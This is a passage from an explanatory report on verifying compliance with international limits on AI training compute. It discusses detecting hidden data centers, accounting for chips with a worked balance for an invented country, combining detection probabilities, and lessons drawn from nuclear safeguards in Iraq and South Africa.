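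Clymer's program succeeded at a different task, classifying buildings it was given. A program that does this correctly may still produce too many false alarms when it searches an entire country. The study calls automated detection "primarily conceptual at present", partly because data centers are hard to distinguish from other industrial buildings. For now, satellites are more useful for checking a suspicious site than for finding one.

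### Power, heat and suppliers

Electricity records could supply some of those addresses. Most commercial buildings use less power at night, whereas a data center draws a large, steady load around the clock. But so do cryptocurrency mines, cold-storage warehouses and some factories. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. A cluster of 30,000 H100s would look much like one of these mines in a utility's records.

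Utilities would also have to cooperate, and a site might not depend on the grid. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a state might be able to power a large cluster covertly. The verifier therefore has to look for unexplained power generation as well as unexplained consumption.

Thermal cameras detect heat instead of visible light. SatVu, a satellite company, launched one in March 2026 with a resolution of up to 3.5 meters. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* claims that the company's images reveal when a data center starts operating. That would help because a finished building looks much the same in ordinary images whether or not its chips are running. But this is a vendor's claim, and the Federation of American Scientists' study leaves thermal images to future research. A warm roof also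 doesn't show whether the heat comes from AI chips or other machines.

A data center needs transformers, chillers, generators and many other specialized parts, so its suppliers may know more about it than satellites can detect. Baker and colleagues suggest using suppliers' public statements and confidential records to find hidden sites. Epoch AI's cost model implies that a site for 30,000 H100s would cost about $1.7 billion, including roughly $500 million for land, buildings and utility work. Wasil and colleagues propose that banks flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware, and that customs officers look for GPU imports far above what a region's declared sites need.

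These checks work best on imported equipment and private companies. A state that produces transformers and chillers domestically can buy them through agencies that already run large construction projects.

### Staff, informants and intelligence agencies

An undeclared data center needs people to build the site, install the chips and train the model, and any of them might reveal it. To show how many people a frontier model can involve, Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in three developers' papers.

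| Model | Core contributors | All listed contributors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 85 | 287 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 222 | 529 |
| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 712 | 1,254 |

The developers define a contributor differently, and the lists probably leave out construction workers, maintenance staff and suppliers. The GPT-4 figures also exclude Microsoft, which supplied the computing infrastructure.

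If each person who knows about a violation has the same independent chance of reporting it, the formula for sampling registered chips also gives the chance that at least one person reports it. With 287 people and a 1 percent chance each, that chance is 94 percent. But all three of these projects were public, and whoever ran a secret one would have every reason to employ fewer people and choose them carefully. With 50 people and a 0.1 percent chance each, the chance that someone reports falls to 5 percent. People's decisions to report are not independent, since a government can silence all of them at once by threatening their families. The number of people needed may also fall as AI takes over more engineering work, though Baker and colleagues expect a project to keep some human managers and maintenance staff.

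A verifier can try to make each person more likely to talk. Baker and colleagues propose rewards, anonymous reporting and regular face-to-face meetings between employees and inspectors. Employees could also confidentially see some of their employer's declarations, so that they would know if any were false. A US program gives people who report securities fraud 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. It paid $83 million to three people who exposed misuse of customer funds at the bank Merrill Lynch.

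Interviews are less useful for finding undeclared data centers than for checking declared ones, because inspectors can interview only people they know about, and staff at a secret site will not appear on any list. Interviews are more likely to help when inspectors speak to people who worked on, or supplied equipment to, both declared and secret projects.

Intelligence agencies can search for undeclared data centers without the prover's permission by recruiting informants, intercepting communications and breaking into computer systems. According to Baker and colleagues, the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies rather than from its own work. But an agency may be unwilling to reveal how it obtained its evidence, and rival governments may not trust its claims unless they know this.

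*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, argues that human sources will become more important as AI fills other channels with noise and disinformation. It also warns that counterintelligence services may use AI to predict where an intelligence officer will operate, which would make those sources harder to reach.

### Main method or supplement?

Researchers disagree about how much to rely on satellites. Wasil and colleagues put remote sensing first in their list of methods that a country can use without the suspect's permission. They consider infrared images particularly promising because the heat from GPUs is difficult to mask. Baker and colleagues classify satellite images, supplier information and open sources as supplementary to their six main approaches, which rely on security features in chips, devices attached to chips, and people.

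The two groups applied different tests. Wasil and colleagues include methods that could detect a violation, while acknowledging that an owner could build underground or conceal the cooling. Baker and colleagues reserve their main list for methods that might work against every form of evasion they identified, and they judge that a determined state could hide a data center even from a verifier that used satellites well.

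The stricter test is more appropriate for the claim that a state has no hidden cluster, because the state most likely to cheat is also the one most able to pay for concealment. Satellite images that show no hidden cluster would be much stronger evidence about a commercial company, which usually has to build quickly and cheaply.

Satellites can still help against a state by making it take extra steps to hide a data center. Baker and colleagues give the example of an underwater data center, which would be hard to see from above but might require help from one of the few companies that know how to build one. Underground construction also tends to cost more and involve more people, any of whom might inform the verifier.

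### Training spread over many sites

Large sites are easier to find, so a prover has a reason to divide a run among small ones. Developers already train across separate buildings. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model in several data centers, connected by its own fast network.

Training over ordinary internet connections is harder because chips must exchange updates over much slower links. An early public example is INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that the startup Prime Intellect trained in 2024 on up to 112 H100s across three continents. Training it on a trillion tokens took about 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, at the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That is less than a hundredth of the EU's 10<sup>25</sup> threshold. Prime Intellect reported that the chips spent about 83 percent of the time computing when the run spanned three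 continents, and 96 percent when it stayed within the United States.

Other groups have since trained larger models over ordinary internet connections, so INTELLECT-1's size is not the limit in 2026. But there appears to be no public example of a frontier-scale run done this way, and efficiency at that scale could be much lower.

If a prover could match the 83 percent figure with far more chips, it would need about 36,000 H100s spread over separate sites to do the work of 30,000 in one building. With 1,000 chips at each of 36 sites, each site would draw about 2 megawatts, well below the 10-megawatt mark, and its cooling equipment would look like a hospital's. The extra 6,000 chips would make the scheme only slightly easier to detect through a registry.

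More sites also give the verifier more chances to find one. If each has an independent 5 percent chance of discovery, the chance of finding at least one of the 36 is 84 percent. At 1 percent each, it is 30 percent. But a single site with 1,000 chips may look like an ordinary business, and the verifier would need network records, invoices or an informant to connect it with the other 35.

Baker and colleagues therefore consider chain-of-custody checks and whistleblower programs better suited to this problem than searches for buildings. If 36,000 registered chips leave their declared sites, a full count at those sites will fall 36,000 short of the registry, wherever the chips went. For chips that were never registered, such as many older GPUs, the verifier depends mostly on people to reveal them.

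### How large and how long-lived a secret project could be

Koopmanschap and Barten roughly estimate the largest possible hidden cluster by subtracting the AI chips that can be traced to an owner from the total. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million chips and traces 15.7 million of them to a known owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could also trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. This is not a firm upper limit, since a chip's owner can be known when its location is not. Allowing for deliberate concealment, they conclude that a verifier cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e.

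A more detailed model accompanies AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario the project recommends rather than predicts, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The model assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement and that both governments are competent. According to a reader's comment quoting the result under *Additional research for Plan A*, China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute, with 80 percent confidence, before the US had unambiguous evidence of a violation. With 45 million H100e in the world, that would be 45,000 to 630,000 H100e. The model's median is 1.5 million H100e because the scenario's agreement comes when the world has many more chips.

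*Introducing Plan A*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports an estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. Most would be in giant data centers, and customer records from companies such as NVIDIA and TSMC would lead to the rest. This seems optimistic. Epoch AI has located less than half of the world's AI compute, and NVIDIA's records did not reveal where Megaspeed's missing 50,000 GPUs had gone. Governments with legal powers and inspectors should do much better than Epoch AI, but nobody has tried. The remaining 1.5 percent would be about 675,000 H100e out of 45 million. AI Futures Project says its team had differing intuitions about covert projects and remains substantially uncertain.

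Those figures describe how many chips a project could obtain. There appears to be no well-tested estimate of how long it could stay hidden, but if the chance of detection is a constant d per year, the chance that it stays hidden for t years is (1 − d)<sup>t</sup>. The study by the Federation of American Scientists puts the usual time from planning a data center to opening it at 18 to 30 months. The last column of the table uses 18 months.

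| Chance of detection per year | Detected during a 100-day run | Detected during the run or the 18 months before it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 33% |
| 50% | 17% | 71% |
| 90% | 47% | 98% |

Even if the verifier would find 90 percent of secret projects within a year, a 100-day run would have a slightly better than even chance of finishing before it was found. The verifier has much more time to detect the preparation for the run, and satellite images are most informative during construction. A prover who put the chips in an existing building could avoid much of that exposure. The verifier would then depend more on noticing the chips' disappearance, the new power connection or the people involved.

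If another source provides a suspicious address after construction has ended, the verifier can still check archived satellite images to see what the builders installed before the roof went on.

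## Adding up the evidence

By this stage, a verifier has sales records, a registry, inspection results and a list of suspicious buildings. To judge a claim about hidden training, the verifier must first combine the records into an upper bound on unaccounted-for compute, then estimate how likely a cluster within that bound is to have escaped every search.

### A balance for an invented country

The country in this example and all its figures are invented. For simplicity, each of its chips counts as 1 H100e. The verifier is 95 percent confident in each margin of error.

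| Entry | Chips (H100e) | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Imported, including an allowance for smuggling | 800,000 | ±10,000 |
| Made in the country | + 150,000 | ±15,000 |
| Legacy GPUs, from old sales estimates | + 50,000 | ±15,000 |
| Exported, with a matching import abroad | − 40,000 | None |
| Destroyed in front of inspectors | − 10,000 | None |
| **Should be in the country** | **950,000** | |
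| Registered chips at their declared sites | − 884,000 | Up to 2,650 too high |
| Legacy GPUs that inspectors have located | − 36,000 | None |
| **Not located** | **30,000** | |

The missing 30,000 chips fall into three groups. Owners registered 890,000 modern chips, but 6,000 of those were not at their declared sites. Another 10,000 modern chips apparently never entered the registry. The remaining 14,000 are legacy GPUs.

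Because 30,000 is only the best estimate, the upper bound also has to allow for errors. If the three errors in the supply figures are independent, they will partly cancel, and the verifier can combine them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares:

upper bound = 30,000 + √(10,000² + 15,000² + 15,000²) + 2,650 ≈ 56,000

The figure of 2,650 comes from the inspections. Inspectors picked 1,000 of the 884,000 chips at random and found them all, so up to about 0.3 percent could still be missing.

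The errors may not be independent. For example, a mistake in converting chips to H100e could skew the estimates of imports and domestic production in the same direction. Adding the errors in full gives a safer bound of about 73,000. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) warns about this kind of accumulation.

| Training run (FLOP) | H100s needed for 100 days | With 56,000 H100e | With 73,000 H100e |
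|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 2,900 | Enough for 19 runs | Enough for 25 runs |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 29,000 | Enough for 1 run | Enough for 2 runs |
| 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 146,000 | 38% of the chips needed | 50% of the chips needed |

The verifier can therefore rule out a secret run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 100 days, but neither of the smaller runs. A prover with 37,000 H100s could still complete the largest run in 200 days using 8-bit arithmetic. The bound covers only chips inside the country, so the verifier would have to check separately for chips rented abroad.

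Tripling the number of inspections at declared sites would lower the bound by less than 2,000. Halving the errors for domestic production and legacy GPUs would lower it by about 9,000. If investigators also found all 30,000 missing chips, the bound would fall to about 17,000, low enough to rule out an ordinary 100-day run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

### Estimating what two lists both miss

The balance gives a number of chips but not their locations. To estimate the number of buildings, the verifier can compare two independent lists of them, a method biologists use to estimate animal populations.

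Suppose one list of AI data centers comes from satellite images and has 80 sites. Another comes from electricity records and has 60, of which 48 are also on the first. The satellite list therefore found 48 of the 60, or 80 percent. If it found the same share of all sites, its 80 sites are 80 percent of the total:

estimated total = 80 × 60 / 48 = 100

Together the lists contain 80 + 60 − 48 = 92 different sites, so an estimated 8 are on neither. Allowing only for chance error, the true number could be anywhere from zero to about 16.

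The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make a site more or less likely to be on the other. Concealed sites can easily break that assumption. Suppose the country has another 10 data centers in underground military bases with their own generators. Satellites can't see them, and the electricity company has no record of them, so the lists still contain 80 and 60 sites with 48 in common. The method can't count sites that had no chance of appearing on either list, so the estimate is still 100, but the true total is 110.

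A milder problem arises if the people who compile one list consult the other. If the electricity team copied 10 of its 60 sites from the satellite list, it found only 50 independently, and 38 of those are also on the satellite list. The estimated total then rises to about 105 sites, with 13 on neither list instead of 8. Keeping the two teams apart until both have finished would prevent this.

The method is most useful for estimating how many ordinary owners have neglected to declare their sites, but it can't establish that a state has no secret sites. It also counts buildings rather than chips, even though one missing site with 30,000 chips matters much more than eight with 1,000 each.

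### When detection probabilities multiply

Several weak checks can add up to a strong one if they fail independently. The chance that all of them miss a violation is then the product of their individual chances of missing it:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p<sub>1</sub>) × (1 − p<sub>2</sub>) × (1 − p<sub>3</sub>)

Three checks with a 50 percent chance each would together detect 87.5 percent of violations.

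Now suppose the checks share a cause of failure. Half of all violators are good at concealment, and each check has a 10 percent chance of catching each one. The other half are careless, and for them the chance is 90 percent. Each check still catches 50 percent of violators on average, but the three together catch 27 percent of the skilled violators and 99.9 percent of the careless ones, or about 64 percent of all violators.

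A fourth check of the same kind would add little. Almost all violators who have passed the first three are skilled, so the fourth has only about a 10 percent chance of catching them.

Baker and colleagues describe their six layers of verification as "largely independent". That may be true of a power sensor and a whistleblower, but it is less convincing for whistleblowers and staff interviews, because a government could silence both with the same threats. Network taps and power sensors would also both miss a hidden cluster, because inspectors can't attach them to a building they haven't found.

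A verifier could deal with this by grouping checks according to what would defeat them. It would count only the strongest check in each group, then multiply the probabilities of missing a violation across groups. This probably understates the chance of detection somewhat, but it avoids the false confidence that comes from treating five similar checks as independent. Five independent checks that each caught 90 percent of violations would together miss only one in 100,000, a rate that no real system is likely to achieve.

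### What a clean result means

A 90 percent chance of detecting a violation does not mean that a country with a clean result is 90 percent likely to have complied. That likelihood also depends on the verifier's prior, the probability of cheating that the verifier assumed before the check. If the check never raises false alarms,

chance of cheating after a clean result = prior × (1 − d) / (1 − prior × d)

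where d is the chance of detection.

| Prior chance of cheating | After a clean check, d = 50% | d = 80% | d = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 5% | 2% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 33% | 17% | 5% |

An ally who initially sees a 1 percent chance of cheating and a rival who sees a 50 percent chance can accept the same evidence and still disagree. If a check with an 80 percent chance of catching cheating finds none, the ally has almost no doubt left, but the rival still sees a one-in-six chance of cheating. A verifier would therefore be more useful if it published the chance of detection for each size of violation instead of a single probability of compliance. Each government could then apply its own prior.

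Mistakes about independence also affect this calculation. With a 10 percent prior, three clean checks would lower the chance of cheating to 1.4 percent if the checks were independent. The chance would be 3.9 percent with the mix of skilled and careless violators, and 7.5 percent if the verifier knew that this government was skilled at concealment.

The prior can also depend on the checks, because a government that expects to be caught is less likely to cheat. The IAEA lists deterrence as one of its objectives but calls it essentially non-quantifiable. It also says in its safeguards glossary that absolute assurance is impossible, and it promises only "credible assurances" that states are keeping to their obligations.

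### How nuclear inspectors balance the books

Nuclear safeguards are the closest tested precedent for adding up evidence in this way. Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted For* gives the basic formula for material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = (starting inventory + additions − removals) − ending inventory

Some MUF is normal for bulk material such as uranium powder, because measurements are imperfect and material sticks to equipment. MUF should be zero for separate items such as chips, so a registry with every serial number should balance exactly, and any difference needs investigating. The invented country's figures don't balance exactly, partly because those for smuggling, domestic production and legacy GPUs are estimates.

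The IAEA also decides in advance how much missing material matters. According to Baker, its inspections aim to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one weapon. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For the most sensitive material, the target is a 90 to 95 percent chance of detection. Inspectors visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material, so that they can notice a loss before anyone finishes a weapon. Critics say the quantities are two to eight times too large.

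A chip agreement could set its significant quantity at 29,000 H100e, the number needed for a 100-day run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. To notice a loss before such a run finished, the verifier would have to close the balance more often than every 100 days. Detecting longer runs with fewer chips would require a smaller significant quantity, as the critics argue is also needed for uranium.

### Iraq's missing facilities

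Iraq had accepted comprehensive safeguards, but good accounts did not reveal its weapons program, because the safeguards concentrated on declared facilities and Iraq built secret ones. Iran, Libya and Syria also built secret facilities, and Baker reports that the standard safeguards failed to detect those too. He found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under these safeguards, which is what one would expect if accounting works well and cheaters therefore avoid it. A state under a chip agreement would have the same reason to use chips that never entered the registry.

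After the discovery in Iraq, governments negotiated the Additional Protocol, an agreement that lets inspectors visit nearly any location in a state. Baker found no known major failure of the combined system. But that system has had few tests, since Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapons program while a protocol applied.

The search for undeclared facilities also remains slower and less systematic than the accounting. In 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether undeclared activities existed in 60 of the 132 states with both agreements in force. Baker found that the IAEA had investigated undeclared facilities in four states. In three of them, tips from intelligence agencies were the main or only reason for the investigation. The fourth was Iraq, where the IAEA had special powers after the Gulf War.

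### Checking South Africa's declaration

South Africa is the best example of testing a declaration against production records. It signed a safeguards agreement in September 1991 and declared its nuclear material, including highly enriched uranium from a pilot plant. Other states then asked the IAEA to verify that the declaration was complete. Inspectors could weigh the declared uranium, but they also had to work out how much the plant had produced in total.

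IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes how a team checked whether South Africa's declared uranium inventory was complete. The team compared the uranium entering the enrichment plant with the uranium leaving it and found an apparent discrepancy. One possible cause was the depleted uranium left over from enrichment, which the plant had measured poorly because it was worth little. The team then checked the declared production against records of transfers between facilities, equipment availability and electricity consumption. These records agreed with each other and with the declaration, and the team reported "no evidence" that the inventory was incomplete.

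In March 1993, South Africa's president announced that the country had built nuclear weapons and later dismantled them. IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) records that the program had dug two test shafts at Vastrap, in the Kalahari desert. The team had visited Vastrap in 1992, taken samples and found no evidence of nuclear testing. As far as is known, that finding was correct, because South Africa had abandoned the site without a test. The finding about the inventory was also correct, because South Africa had melted down the uranium from its weapons before the agreement took effect and included it in the declaration. The material balance could therefore be complete without showing what the material had been used for.

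The team examined thousands more records to resolve the discrepancy. By September 1993, clarifications from South African officials had substantially reduced it, and the IAEA judged the declared amount consistent with what the plant could have produced. *High-Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons* (Cochran, 1993), an outside estimate, was less reassuring. It put the stock at 731 kilograms, give or take 24, enough for 12 Hiroshima-type bombs. It also found an inventory difference of about a sixth of the stock, enough for another two bombs. The IAEA's team had better access to the plant's records, so its conclusion deserves more weight, but the remaining uncertainty was not trivial.

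The check depended partly on luck, because many of South Africa's records went back to the mid-1970s even though the safeguards agreement required it to keep them for only five years. A speaker in a talk published by PNNL, a US national laboratory, credits these 15 years of records with making the assessment possible. For chips, this is a strong reason to require factories, sellers and data centers to preserve their records now, before any agreement exists. South Africa also cooperated and had already given up its weapons, so the case doesn't show how well the method would work against a government that forged its records.

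### How chips differ from uranium

Chips are harder to find than nuclear material because they have no radiation signature. Enriching uranium scatters distinctive particles, and inspectors sampling undeclared sites in Iran have found them. Chips leave no comparable trace in a server room after they are removed.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the broader objection that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements experts can check independently, while AI has no equivalent for detecting harmful outcomes in advance. This is a serious problem for rules about what a model can do, but it matters less for a limit on hidden compute, because inspectors can count chips and measure power.

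An undeclared data center is also weaker evidence of cheating than an undeclared enrichment plant. Baker points out that states generally have no peaceful reason to hide a nuclear facility, whereas companies conceal data centers for ordinary commercial reasons. A strict duty to declare would make an undeclared site more suspicious.

Chip verifiers have an advantage over nuclear verifiers because chip factories are concentrated in fewer places than uranium mines and nuclear facilities. Growth in the chip stock cancels part of this advantage. If the invented country doubled its stock and the percentage errors stayed the same, its supply error would grow from about 23,000 to 47,000 H100e, while a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would still need only 29,000.

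Inspecting registered chips could remain affordable even as their number grows. Baker considered a world with 2.5 billion AI chips, in which a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a year. Inspectors would have to examine 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year for a 90 percent chance of detecting it. He roughly estimates that the IAEA already examines about 140,000 items a year in nuclear inventories alone.

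### Responding to a discrepancy

The 30,000 missing chips in the invented country would not prove a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest a series of increasingly severe responses to ambiguous findings like this one.

The first is to ask for clarification, ideally through a permanent commission of experts from both sides. The country might produce repair records for some of the missing chips, or show that others had been in transit. Even a false answer can help. When the IAEA asked Syria about some suspicious material, Syria said it was for shielding hospital radiation rooms, but according to the shipping documents it was for acid filtration.

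If the answers don't resolve the matter, the verifier can concentrate on the sites, companies or employees involved. Inspectors might interview the staff and recount every chip at the sites where the 6,000 registered chips had been, which would be too expensive to do everywhere. The IAEA likewise sometimes has a facility redo its whole inventory. If the dispute is about what declared chips did, the verifier could also ask for more intrusive access, such as letting people read code that normally only automated programs check.

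In an emergency, the verifier could demand that the country switch off some or all of its declared clusters during the investigation. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, turning off 884,000 chips for a week would cost about $300 million. A halt would stop any violation on those chips, but a hidden cluster would keep running, so a halt makes most sense when the evidence points to misuse of a declared site. If chips are missing, suspending new deliveries would be cheaper and at least keep the gap from growing.

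The last step is a penalty. Baker and colleagues suggest that enforcers could impose a partial penalty for an ambiguous violation, so that a prover cannot build a large violation out of many small ones. The agreement should specify who decides on penalties. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't set any, so the IAEA reports serious cases to the United Nations and leaves the response to governments, which can be slow. The United States accused Russia of violating a missile treaty about five years after Russia began developing the missile in question, and eventually withdrew from the treaty.

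An agreement also needs a rule for a country that refuses to cooperate. The IAEA can in principle report a state simply because it cannot verify compliance, but according to Baker, it seems to reserve such reports for cases with fairly clear evidence of a serious violation. A chip agreement could avoid some of this hesitation by setting deadlines for answers and access, and making a missed deadline itself a violation.

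### The cost of false alarms

The verifier has to balance missed violations against false alarms when deciding what discrepancy should trigger an investigation. The table applies the invented country's supply error to two cases: an honest country that can account for every chip, and a country that has hidden 29,000. Both cases assume that errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve).

| Investigate if more chips than this seem missing | Chance of a false alarm for the honest country | Chance of noticing 29,000 hidden chips |
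|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20% | 94% |
| 20,000 | 5% | 77% |
| 30,000 | 0.6% | 47% |

Even with a 5 percent false alarm rate, ordering a halt after every alarm would mostly punish honest countries if cheating is rare. Suppose one country in 100 is cheating and the verifier investigates above 20,000. On average, the checks would flag about five honest countries and catch the cheater about three-quarters of the time, so only about one alarm in seven would be real.

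A suspected violation is more likely to be real if a second, independent investigation confirms it. If that investigation confirms 90 percent of real violations and wrongly confirms 5 percent of false alarms, about three-quarters of the confirmed cases will be real. This is the main argument for starting with questions that are easy to answer and keeping halts and penalties for later. But the second investigation has to use different evidence. If both rely on the same wrong import figure, the second will repeat the first one's mistake.

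False alarms also cause political problems. Honest governments may leave an agreement if inspectors keep accusing them, and other members may stop taking alarms seriously. A cheating government could exploit this by causing harmless discrepancies until inspectors grew tired of investigating them.

Raising the threshold would reduce these costs but make slow cheating easier. A country that hid 5,000 chips every quarter would stay below a quarterly threshold of 20,000, but would have hidden 30,000 after a year and a half. The verifier should therefore carry every unexplained chip forward into the next balance.
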